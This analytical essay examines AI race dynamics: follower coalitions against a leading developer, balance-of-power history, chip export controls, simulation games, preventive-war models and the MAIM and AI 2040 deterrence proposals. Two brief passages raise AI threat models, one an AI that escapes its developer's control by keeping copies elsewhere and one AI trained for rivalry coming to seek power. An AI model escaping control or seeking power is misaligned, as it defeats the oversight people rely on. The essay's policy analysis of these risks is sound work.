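A coalition may do best by running its better model on all its members' chips. Suppose, very roughly, that strength is model quality multiplied by the number of chips. One follower has a quality of 2 and one unit of chips, for a strength of 2. Another has a quality of 1 and three units of chips, for a strength of 3. If they share the better model, they have a quality of 2 on four units of chips, for a strength of 8, which beats even a leader with a strength of 7. Two identical followers, each with a quality of 1 and three units of chips, would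 reach only 6 together.

So followers with different shortages make the most useful allies, as when one has the better model and the other has more chips. But sharing the model requires a lot of trust. Its owner hands over its main asset all at once and can't take it back, because the partner can keep a copy after the coalition ends. The partner, however, can withdraw its chips at any time.

A coalition also gains more when the contest depends on the amount of work done than when it depends on the quality of that work. Extra copies of a weaker model help the coalition compete at writing software, running factories or testing many research ideas. But they may be nearly useless if the leader's AI can find a strategy or a weapon that no other AI can understand, much as a hundred average chess players who confer would still lose to a champion. A fast takeoff makes quality more likely to decide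 the contest, because even a short time lead then means a large difference in quality.

### How long rivals have to unite

A coalition that could beat the leader today may be too weak by the time it forms. Take strengths of 4, 3 and 3, and suppose that the leader doubles its strength every six months while each follower takes 12. If the followers' strengths add, the two sides are equal after t months when

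4 × 2^(t/6) = 6 × 2^(t/12)

This simplifies to 2^(t/12) = 1.5, so t is about seven months. At that point the leader and the coalition of two followers each have a strength of 9, and afterwards the leader is stronger. If all growth is six times as fast, the leader overtakes the coalition after about five weeks.

The time limit is very sensitive to how well the followers' strengths combine:

| k | Followers' combined strength at the start | Time left | Time left if growth is six times as fast |
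|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 7.6 | 11 months | 8 weeks |
| 1 | 6 | 7 months | 5 weeks |
| 1.5 | 4.8 | 3 months | 2 weeks |
| 2 | 4.2 | 1 month | 5 days |
| Above 2.4 | Less than 4 | None | None |

The followers have limited time to form a coalition only because the leader is growing faster. If all three parties grow at the same rate, the followers can wait as long as they like. The leading companies are roughly in this position now, since Anthropic and OpenAI are still about level. Time would become limited if one developer got much more out of automated research than the others.

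Pooling could also extend the deadline by speeding up the followers' research. If joining forces at the start let them double every nine months instead of 12, they would have about ten and a half months. If they could match the leader's pace, there would be no deadline. A speedup is most plausible if computing power limits research, because the coalition would have more of it than either member had alone.

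To use the time, followers have to notice that the leader is pulling away, agree on what to do, and combine their resources. Nobody has tried this with a leading AI project, but some events of the past two years give a sense of the delays:

- METR's team spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up its work. Outsiders who had to infer this from public models would probably need longer.
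- Leaders of rival companies endorsed Amodei's call for pacing within a day in September 2026, but three months later the companies were still slowing down separately.
- Meta set up its new laboratory in the summer of 2025 and released its next major model in April 2026, although it was combining people and chips under a single owner.

At these speeds, the three steps would take more than a year if done one after another. That is too long even for the seven-month case, and in the faster case the followers would have to finish more than ten times as quickly. They could overlap some of the work, send each other model weights within hours, and use AI systems to watch for signs of acceleration or draft an agreement. But officials, boards and courts would still have to decide whether to approve the agreement.

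Followers could avoid much of the delay by agreeing in advance, for example to pool their chips if any outside developer got more than a certain distance ahead. But the leader would have time to respond, and it would need to win over only one of them. If the leader has a strength of 4 and two followers have 3 each, the leader and one follower together have 7 against the other's 3. A follower that expects its partner to accept the leader's offer has a reason to accept first. Followers who run out of time might instead consider sabotage or an attack, neither of which requires outgrowing the leader.

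Growth can also end a coalition after it has won. In the example with four parties, those of size 3, 4 and 5 are safe from each other once they have defeated the party of size 10. But if the largest of the three then doubles every six months and the other two every 12, it will outweigh them combined after about six months. If the two smaller parties foresee this, they may prefer not to join. A lasting coalition between AI developers would therefore need some way to keep its members' growth in step, such as shared access to each new model.

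### The coalition as another project

Kokotajlo considered coalitions as an objection to his argument that one project could win a gradual takeoff. If a leader hoards its discoveries, the other parties could unite and stop it from using theirs. This response could be powerful in his toy model. A leader that found 10% of its new ideas in-house and the rest in public sources would lose 90% of its supply, without the others having to merge anything. A leader that found half of its ideas in-house would lose only half.

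If the coalition publishes its ideas, the leader can use them too. To keep the leader out, the coalition would have to stop publishing and share ideas privately among its members, who might be numerous and prone to leaks. It would also lose contributions from outsiders.

Kokotajlo gives two replies. He thinks a coalition to share AI research would be harder to run than a trade embargo, because research progress depends on a few very able people talking face to face, while an economy depends on the separate actions of millions. He also argues that if such a coalition did succeed, it would be "just another project", so a single project could still gain a decisive advantage.

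The first reply depends on humans doing the research. Once AI systems do most of it, members of a coalition could exchange whole teams of AI researchers as files, along with everything those researchers have learned. Sharing might then become technically easier than an embargo, though the members might not be willing to share so much.

The second reply is partly a matter of definition, but a coalition's strength does conflict with its members' safety from one another. Companies or states that keep separate projects can check each other, as the 3, the 4 and the 5 do after their victory, but they duplicate work, hold back effort and react slowly. Merging into one project removes those weaknesses but creates a new leader. Kokotajlo points out that only a few people would control even a broadly based AI project, whereas almost everyone takes part in the world economy. A country that contributed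 chips and researchers to such a project would be protected from the old leader, but it would need its own way to inspect and stop the project to be protected from the people who ran it.

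## Whether states and companies have united against a leader

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz expected rivals to unite against any state that grew too strong. "In international politics, success leads to failure," he wrote (quoted in Schweller 1994, *Bandwagoning for Profit*). If Waltz was right, the leader in AI will eventually face a coalition. But he drew his theory mainly from the history of modern Europe, where coalitions stopped Louis XIV, Napoleon and Nazi Germany.

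### The record outside Europe

*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) tests the theory elsewhere through eight cases, including the Assyrian Middle East, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. It also checks the results against a larger dataset covering most of recorded international history.

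They counted a state as balancing only if it acted to stop a potential hegemon, a state that might come to control most other states' foreign policy. A state could balance by forming alliances or by building up its own strength, for example by copying the leader's weapons. A state that allied with the potential hegemon against a local enemy counted as bandwagoning. They also judged efforts separately from outcomes, because states might try to balance and fail.

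In the eight cases, one state repeatedly came to dominate the others. China is the clearest example. By the third century BCE, the state of Qin was stronger than any of its six main rivals, and diplomats tried many times to unite the six against it. Qin offered some of them separate deals, bribed their ministers and attacked them one at a time. It conquered the last of them in 221 BCE.

Uniting against a leader sometimes helped another power become dominant. Around 200 BCE, Rhodes and Pergamum asked distant Rome for help against nearby Macedon. Rome defeated Macedon, and within a few decades it dominated Rhodes and Pergamum as well.

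Other coalitions succeeded without help from most of the states they protected. When Persia invaded Greece in 480 BCE, Thebes joined the Persians and Argos stayed neutral. The coalition against Persia still won, and its victory monument names only 31 of several hundred Greek states.

These cases are strong evidence against a universal law, but weaker evidence about what would happen in AI. Conquered farmland made ancient empires richer, which helped them conquer more, whereas a leading AI company mostly grows by selling things. The Chinese states also survived side by side for more than two centuries before Qin won, and even a tenth of that time is longer than most forecasts of the AI race cover.

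When one state threatened to dominate Europe, powers from the edge of the system, such as Russia and later the United States, joined its opponents. The AI race may lack this advantage. No large uncommitted power remains outside it, unless a company or country that nobody now counts as a contender becomes one.

### Land powers and sea powers

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, defend balance-of-power theory by limiting it to continental systems such as Europe's. They examined five centuries of alliances and found that European states often united against the strongest land power. But the more power the leading sea power had, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it were, and states allied with it more often than against it. Levy and Thompson attribute this to sea powers caring more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers.

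Historians disagree about whether states have united against a leader even in Europe. In *Correspondence* (1995), critics of the historian Paul Schroeder fault his concepts but accept his evidence that, on the whole, states do not balance against a leader. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), Nexon reviews four books and concludes that they give strong grounds for rejecting the idea that a balance of power is the normal condition of international politics. In a blog post on the review, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory* (2009), he allows that a weak version of the theory might survive if it kept Waltz's account of how states try to balance but dropped his prediction that a balance results.

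Levy and Thompson's distinction between sea powers and land powers seems the most useful one for AI. Today's leading developers resemble a sea power because they sell access to their models and want as many customers as possible, so other countries have more to gain from joining them than from resisting. A developer close to superintelligence might be more like a land power, able to threaten everyone's independence. Other countries would have time to notice this change and respond if takeoff were slow, but if it were fast, they might still be signing contracts to buy access when the change happened.

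### Why states join the leader or wait

A state that helps to stop a hegemon also protects states that contribute nothing. Kaufman and colleagues note that distant states therefore tend to leave the work to the hegemon's neighbours, who are in more danger. Software from California reaches Brazil as easily as Canada, so an AI leader has no neighbours in more danger than other states, and no country has a special reason to act first.

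States may also not know whom to oppose. An alliance against one rising power can help another, as happened with Rome. This is a practical problem in AI, where a new model typically leads for about seven weeks. A group formed to contain OpenAI in early 2026 might by summer have mainly helped Anthropic.

Some states join the leader out of fear and others for profit, which Schweller's article calls "bandwagoning for profit." Italy declared war on France in June 1940, when Germany had nearly won, hoping to share the spoils. A leader can encourage rivals to join it by offering one a better deal than the rest, as Qin did. Amodei's entente strategy includes a more benign version of this offer.

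States can fail to build up their own strength because the necessary reforms would hurt powerful groups at home. For example, a government that wants to build data centres quickly may have to overrule local residents and electricity companies.

Americans disagree about what this implies for US policy. The think tank Defense Priorities describes a dispute between "primacists", who believe American dominance is stable, and "restrainers", who believe pursuing it provokes others to balance against the United States. The record suggests that dominance provokes balancing less reliably than the restrainers fear, especially if the dominant state is a valuable trading partner.

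### Chips and computing power

Segal estimates in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. Even a coalition of every country except the United States would have had only a third as much as the United States. Middle powers such as the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states together had less than China by these figures, though other estimates put their combined share above China's.

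Caplow expected no coalition against a leader as strong as the United States, and so far other countries have mostly joined it. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China in 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own restrictions on the machines in 2023. In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, an agreement on supply chains for chips and AI, with partners including Japan, South Korea and Britain. Both arrangements help the United States against China, its main follower, so they count as bandwagoning under Kaufman and colleagues' rules. Profit doesn't fully explain why countries joined, since the Dutch gave up sales and acted partly under American pressure.

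Allies that join the leader's export controls also depend on what the leader decides next. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the American government. The Dutch restrictions on chipmaking machines stayed in place.

China mostly counters the leader by itself, through its own chip industry. It has also looked for partners, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. But such a body can give China influence over standards without giving it more computing power.

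States have used joint computing projects both to counter the leader and to side with it. The European Union has announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories", large shared data centres meant to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. The fund is small compared with the more than $300 billion that, according to Chatham House, large American technology companies invested in data centres and other infrastructure in 2025 alone. The United Arab Emirates sided with the leader, agreeing in 2025 to host a large data centre for OpenAI. It gets computing power on its own soil, but the chips need American export licences.

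Countries without leading models usually pay for access to them. Segal counts 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. He warns that companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax or regulation. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that access to a leading model can end suddenly. Depending on a leader in this way is neither balancing against it nor deliberately joining it, but it makes balancing harder later.

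Chatham House expects the fear of dependence to produce more competitors. It cites rising defence budgets, demand for AI with both civilian and military uses, and governments' wish for suppliers they control. If investors lost faith in the most expensive models, attention might also shift to cheaper open ones. Chatham House calls its forecast speculative. The forecast is mainly about who sells and uses AI, and a country could have a thriving defence-software industry while still being years from building a frontier model.

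Segal doubts that middle powers can catch up at the frontier. He thinks the gap could become too wide to close if AI starts to improve itself and still needs enormous computing power.

### Companies and open weights

Companies have beaten leaders by uniting. In 2007, the year Apple launched the iPhone, Google and 33 other companies formed the Open Handset Alliance around Google's free Android software. Android phones outsold iPhones within three years, although Apple kept much of the industry's profit. The members didn't need to trust each other much, because each made its own phones and Google earned its money from advertising.

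The nearest equivalent in AI to an alliance against the leader is the release of open-weight models. A follower that can't sell its model for much may gain more by giving it away, because other companies then build on it and the leader has to charge less. Such releases balance against the leader even if the followers don't intend it and have no agreement with each other. Some companies have also organised formally. In 2023, IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance, with more than 50 organisations, to promote open development.

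Followers have had a modest effect on the leaders so far. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day, but American companies then spent record sums on computing. Customers evidently still pay for the best model. The leader can also study any method that a follower publishes.

An open-weight model makes a small country less dependent on the developer, but not independent. Nobody can withdraw a copy that the country has already downloaded, but the developer can keep the next version to itself. A developer that trails the leader also has less reason to share its models as it catches up. Mark Zuckerberg argued strongly for open models in 2024, but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

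Mergers can help a follower without creating a coalition. Google combined its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google took first place on the Epoch index about two years later. It would probably have improved anyway, but the merger stopped the two laboratories from duplicating work.

Partnerships rarely divide companies into opposing sides. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI in late 2025, when it also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Google competes with Anthropic for first place but also supplies it with chips and owns part of it. Investors with stakes in several contenders are hedging, since they profit whichever one wins. Apple joined a leader, agreeing in January 2026 to use Google's Gemini models in its Siri assistant.

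One European deal looks more like balancing against the leader. In September 2025 the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral and became its largest shareholder. Alliances usually work better when the partners have different strengths, as these two do, but ASML sells its machines to chipmakers that mostly supply Mistral's larger rivals.

### Plans for a coalition of middle powers

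In 2025, Alex Amadori and three co-authors modelled the choices of middle powers, assuming that superpowers race for AI that gives overwhelming military strength. A middle power that sides with one of them makes what they call a "vassal's wager". The wager pays off only if that superpower wins, avoids a devastating war, keeps control of its AI, and then respects its ally's sovereignty even though nothing forces it to. If each of these had a 70% chance, the wager would pay off about 24% of the time.

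One proposal is for middle powers to form a coalition that forbids superintelligence among its members and uses trade restrictions to press others to join. The pressure would grow as membership grew. Early members would take the greatest risk because the coalition would be weakest when the United States or China first retaliated.

Haydn Belfield has proposed joining the leader under certain conditions. Under his plan, the United States and its allies would put the largest training runs in a shared public-private project, and countries would get advanced chips only if they accepted inspections. The plan is easier to start because it begins with the countries that have most of the chips, but allies would have a say only if the United States wanted them to.

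A 2026 plan for multi-sovereign deterrence is more ambitious. France, Britain, the European Union or other willing countries would start an open coalition and announce in advance which AI projects they would act against. They would also try to bring in the superpowers. An international organisation would then concentrate most frontier computing in a few monitored sites and give members access to the AI it developed.

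The plan's best idea is its voting rule, which would let around 30% of the members switch off the computing, or nine states in a body of 30. A leader can usually break a coalition by winning over one important member. Under this rule, it would have to win over 22 of the 30 to prevent a shutdown. But any nine states with a grievance could also stop everyone's work, which gives both superpowers a reason to stay out.

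The organisation would be modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four other countries under a common authority. But West Germany, the member whose industry the others feared most, was still under Allied occupation when it signed in 1951. No coalition has comparable power over the United States or China. An off switch can be installed on American chips only if the American government allows it.

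The plan also assumes that computing will remain easy to track. By its own estimate, better methods let the same hardware do roughly ten times as much every year. At that rate, a project that now needs 100,000 chips would need only about 1,000 in two years, and inspectors would have to find much smaller sites. The plan's answer is to monitor ever smaller amounts of computing, which also makes the monitoring more intrusive.

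Middle powers have more leverage than their share of computing suggests. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, South Korea makes most of the specialised memory for AI chips, and Japan makes many of the materials. Together they could deny the leader new chips, even though they could not build a rival to its models. All three now use this leverage mainly to support the United States, and their companies would lose enormous sales if they changed that. A cutoff would also take time to have an effect, because the leader would keep every chip it already had. It could matter a great deal in a takeoff lasting years, but hardly at all in a software explosion lasting months.

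### Alliances in simulation games

No government has yet had to respond to a rival on the verge of a decisive lead in AI, but players of the strategy game Intelligence Rising have done so many times. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

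In the standard game, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, they invest in AI research and choose a few policy actions, openly or in secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often with dice. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences. The other 38 were for existing groups, including 16 at universities or for academics and students, seven for think tanks and charities, four for AI companies and two for insurers. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI or were training to.

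The players usually formed two blocs along national lines. The Chinese government and company teams spent most of their turns planning together without being told to. American companies also sided with their government, but they often wanted favours in return and acted behind its back more often than Chinese companies did. Often one bloc was ahead in AI and the other in cyber power, so the second could steal what the first had built.

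In the games, several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn, so there was no single winner. In "quite a few" games, the runner-up bloc attacked the leader to stop it from reaching that level. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, and when they did, at least one team with substantial research capacity usually broke the agreement in secret. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that a good outcome often requires an earlier agreement that the winner will respect the other side's autonomy.

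In almost every game, facilitators offered teams the choice to delay deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, but no team ever did. Real companies have been somewhat more cautious. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some work in 2026, but neither was close to a final victory.

These results are more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as an estimate of how often it would. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the report. They filled in records for only 17 of the 43 games. Most in-person games were in Britain, and many players were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. The designers deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, although they later found the pace more realistic than they had intended.

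Middle powers can learn little from the game. In early versions, the facilitators tried including teams that neither did advanced AI research nor had authority over those who did, and found that these teams rarely changed the outcome. This result fits Segal's doubts, but it depends on what a facilitator lets such a team do. For example, a Dutch team that stopped exporting chipmaking machines would matter only if the facilitator decided that the leader couldn't manage without them.

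## How threats of sabotage or attack could hold the leader back

In quite a few of the Intelligence Rising games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing first. Real governments might do the same, even if both sides were well informed and would rather avoid a war, because the leader can't make a binding promise to be generous after it wins.

### Why a weakening state might attack

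War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon set out reasons why states may still fail to reach one. One is the commitment problem, in which a settlement depends on a promise that one side will want to break once it is stronger. A declining state may then attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack.

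Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when this happens. Let the leader's chance of winning a war be p today and p + Δ after its power has grown, and let war destroy a fraction d of what is at stake. After the shift, the leader could get (p + Δ)(1 − d) on average by fighting, so it will never accept less. A follower that waits can therefore count on at most 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d). If it fights now, it gets (1 − p)(1 − d) on average. When both sides care mostly about the long run, the follower does better to fight now if

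Δ(1 − d) > d

Suppose the leader would have a 60% chance of winning a war today and a 90% chance later, and war destroys 20% of what is at stake. The follower can expect 32% of the original stakes from fighting now but at most 28% from waiting, because the leader could later expect 72% from fighting. The follower therefore attacks. Both sides would have preferred a lasting 60–40 split, and the leader would willingly promise one today, but the follower has no reason to believe the leader would keep that promise once it could get more by fighting.

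In Powell's model, if war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, an attack is worthwhile only if the shift in power exceeds 25 percentage points. If it would destroy 5%, a shift of slightly more than five points is enough. If it would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough. Nuclear weapons therefore discourage preventive war, while sabotage that destroys little makes acting early more tempting. But the model assumes that a fight settles the matter permanently, and sabotage usually only delays a rival.

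States have often let a rival grow. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly, and in the early 1960s it considered attacking China's nuclear programme but held back. But Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

### What a fast takeoff changes

While power is still shifting, the leader has a reason to avoid war and can offer the follower concessions to stay peaceful. A slow takeoff leaves more time for such concessions. The table uses the same example and assumes that a benefit is worth 10% less for each year of waiting. It also assumes that the leader is as generous as possible, giving the follower everything in dispute until the shift is complete.

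| Length of takeoff | Follower's share of all benefits if it waits | If it attacks at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 42% | 32% |
| 1 year | 35% | 32% |
| 3 months | 30% | 32% |
| 1 month | 29% | 32% |

If the takeoff lasts less than about six and a half months, even this extreme generosity can't buy peace.

The shift is also likely to be larger. If capability doubles every month instead of every year, a six-month lead gives a 64-fold advantage instead of a 1.4-fold one. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined capability, the leader's chance rises from 59% to 98%. An attack would then be worthwhile unless it destroyed more than about 29% of what was at stake.

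The leader could make sabotage or attack less tempting by giving the follower something that adds to the follower's power, such as chips or access to new models. This would reduce the shift in power toward the leader, but the leader would also give up part of its lead.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who find that a military build-up everyone can see shouldn't cause a war. The builder knows its rivals would attack before the build-up gave it an advantage, so it never starts. War requires uncertainty about who is building what. That uncertainty can also lead to an attack on a state that isn't building anything, as when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes Iraq no longer had.

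Better information helps only if it comes early enough. In Powell's account of the 1930s, Britain was unsure for years how much Hitler wanted. It went to war after it became more confident that it could never satisfy him.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed turning the temptation to sabotage or attack the leader into a form of deterrence. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

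They reason that a rival's superintelligence project endangers other states because the rival could either lose control of its AI, putting everyone at risk, or keep control and dominate everyone else. If one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, other states would therefore disable its project before it succeeded. Their options would include covertly interfering with training, openly attacking through computer networks and, as a last resort, physically damaging data centres.

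Hendrycks and his co-authors expect deadlock, because a government has little reason to start a project that its rivals will disable before it succeeds. They combine the threat of sabotage with keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading and staying competitive in AI. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford finds it unclear whether they are predicting this behavior by states or recommending it. He examines MAIM as a prediction and doubts that it would hold.

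How reliable a threat of sabotage must be depends on what the leader stands to gain and lose. Suppose the leader gains V if its project succeeds and loses K if sabotage disables it. The leader should hold back if the chance that sabotage works is greater than V/(V + K). If the gain is nine times the loss, sabotage has to work more than 90% of the time. The more the leader expects to gain from superintelligence, the harder it is to deter by threatening only to disable the project.

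### Whether a rival could tell when to act

A 2025 critique of MAIM by RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr warned that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Mazarr repeats the critique's main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and adds his own. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others, so rivals would have no obvious moment to attack. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

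Recent disagreements about AI progress support this. Analysts who had seen OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss still disagreed about whether AI had caused the acceleration, and METR's team needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to make its estimate. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge from much less information, and its judgment could lead to war.

*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), likewise objects that states couldn't define clear red lines or monitor them. MIRI too wants states to restrain AI development, and it credits MAIM with recognising that states won't remain passive.

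Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to the critics in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They admit that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expect norms to adapt to strategic realities. They also assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the importance of AI as American ones. Mazarr, by contrast, writes that American officials believe they are ahead and can stay there, and that most Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. He accepts that these views could change if one clear threshold came into view.

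In a slow takeoff, it is hard to say when a rival has gone too far, but there is time to negotiate. The danger may be easier to see in a fast takeoff, but a government might have only weeks to confirm it and act.

### Whether sabotage would work

The RAND researchers doubt that either the United States or China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also point out that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could use it to block the attack. A state under threat might therefore reasonably conclude that it should go faster.

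Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that even states with strong cyber forces have rarely done severe, targeted damage through cyberattacks during a war. A leading AI project could also use its own AI to find and repair its weaknesses. If covert operations and cyberattacks stopped working, rivals could only threaten to fire missiles, and that threat is much harder to believe when the target is a nuclear power.

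To catch up, a follower only has to delay the leader by as much as the leader is ahead, which for the United States over China is about seven months. A delay of any given length also sets the leader back further when progress is fast. Losing two months of work leaves a project with about 11% less capability than it would otherwise have had if capability doubles every year, and 75% less if it doubles every month. A fast takeoff therefore gives a follower less time to arrange an attack but makes a successful one far more damaging. The former leader could then attack in return.

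The threat would probably weaken over the years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that algorithms and hardware can keep improving without a huge data centre, so sabotage might slow AI progress but is unlikely to halt it permanently. Rivals would also find a project harder to locate as it needed fewer chips, particularly if it was spread over several sites.

MAIM also works less well against an AI that has escaped its developer's control. A government may hold back to avoid losing its data centres, but an AI with copies elsewhere may have little to lose if someone destroys the original site. If the threat of attack didn't deter the AI, the attack itself would have to stop it.

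### How deterrence could lead to war

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a state might fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there. This mistake would be more likely if the rival had begun to hide its work. They add that MAIM can deter the leaders on both sides only if they already believe in it, and that there may always be someone who hasn't heard that a project crosses a line.

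Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see another danger in the AI systems themselves. States under constant threat of sabotage would want AI that could police their rivals and prevail over them, and training AI for that purpose might encourage it to seek power. But a few years of deadlock could give researchers time to make AI safer, and the pair can't say which effect would be larger.

The RAND researchers called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think that description fits an attempt at total dominance, and that a rival threatening sabotage is defending itself. The AI Frontiers article quotes no rule of war that settles the question, and a government under attack would be unlikely to accept its attacker's claim of self-defence. That claim is strongest when the bid for dominance is obvious and much weaker when the attacker has to infer it from a new data centre.

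### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses this logic. Cold War stability came from each side's confidence that its weapons would survive a first strike, so neither had to rush to use them. Under MAIM, stability would depend on both sides remaining vulnerable to a first strike and ready to launch one.

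Nuclear retaliation also differs from sabotage in its severity. It would do the attacker far more harm than a successful attack would do it good, so even a small chance of retaliation can deter. If the harm would be 20 times the gain, a 5% chance is enough, compared with the success rate of more than 90% that sabotage needed in the earlier example.

A nuclear explosion is also unmistakable, and states can count missiles. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) objects to treating AI as weapons that governments can count and cap, because AI is a general technology that depends on chips, factories and talent. NIPP also thinks China gains from slowing everyone else while it tries to catch up. If so, mutual sabotage would suit a follower better than a leader, and the leader would be reluctant to endorse it.

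Nuclear weapons may reduce the need for MAIM. As long as a follower's arsenal can survive an attack, a leader with much better AI would still risk its own cities by trying to conquer the follower. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, ask whether AGI will end this protection, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI might locate submarines and missiles or disable the systems that command them. A follower that expected to lose this protection would be under the most pressure to act while its arsenal still worked. But a war at that stage could be nuclear and destroy more than half of what was at stake, so by Powell's condition a full attack still wouldn't be worthwhile. Limited sabotage would look more attractive, provided the leader didn't respond with a larger war.

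Mazarr proposes copying another part of Cold War strategy, with the United States and China formally promising not to attack each other's AI projects. Both would also improve their intelligence gathering, keep up in AI, and harden and disperse their AI infrastructure so that no first strike could succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise relies on resilience to discourage conflict without slowing American progress.

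This approach would make sabotage harder and less necessary, though it would also remove a check on the leader. It works if Mazarr is right that AI will bring power gradually. But if one side could gain a decisive advantage within months, a well-protected data centre would help it do so.

### Racing against a rival that can steal and sabotage

Supporters of racing often assume that the first country to build AGI will keep its advantage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the supporters' view as a game and then revise it in three steps. Each number in the game is the value of an outcome to one country.

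| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After theft, sabotage and doubts about dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, racing is better whatever the rival does. In the third row, the value of racing alone falls from 4 to 3, mostly because it is hard to stay far enough ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at levels 2 to 3 on a five-level security scale, but keeping out the most capable states requires level 5. A rival could therefore steal the leader's model, and if theft failed, it could turn to sabotage or attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think a small lead may not bring dominance, so the winner might need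 to be many steps ahead.

They conclude that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only if "dominant" means strictly dominant. A country that races does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races, so it still has no reason to risk holding back. The decision changes in the last row. If mutual restraint is worth 5, holding back is better once the chance that the rival will do the same exceeds one in three.

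Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact numbers, which they chose mainly to show the order of the outcomes. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5 instead of 5, the order would be the same but the required chance would be two in three. Theft and sabotage can make racing less rewarding, but a country also needs some confidence in its rival before it stops racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour cooperation for this reason and remain undecided about deterrence.

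### Inspections backed by force in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), written by a team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, combines cooperation with a threat of force. In the detailed scenario it recommends, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Under the AI 2040 plan, each side would know where nearly all of the other's AI chips were. Inspectors would visit data centres, and each government would install devices in the other's facilities to enforce limits on training. Researchers would publish their work so that no company could hide a dangerous breakthrough. The plan also lets many companies and countries catch up to near the frontier, according to Buteau in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*.

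The newest data centres would be built in places such as Canada and Mongolia, within reach of the other side. If either government broke the agreement, its rival could destroy the computers needed to benefit from the breach. The writers call this mutually assured compute destruction.

This design answers several objections to MAIM. Each side would learn from inspections when the other had broken an agreed rule, so neither would have to guess from satellite pictures. The design also addresses the commitment problem. If followers can catch up, the expected shift in power is smaller. If everyone can see the chips, the threat of attack can deter a build-up, as in Debs and Monteiro's account.

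Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that governments could put the plan in place. It aims to cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power, which would still leave 100,000 of every ten million chips unaccounted for. It also moves from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in roughly three years, though by its own assessment many of the necessary systems don't exist yet. Governments would have to trust each other's first declarations, the inspectors and the monitoring equipment. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, would also have its own interests.

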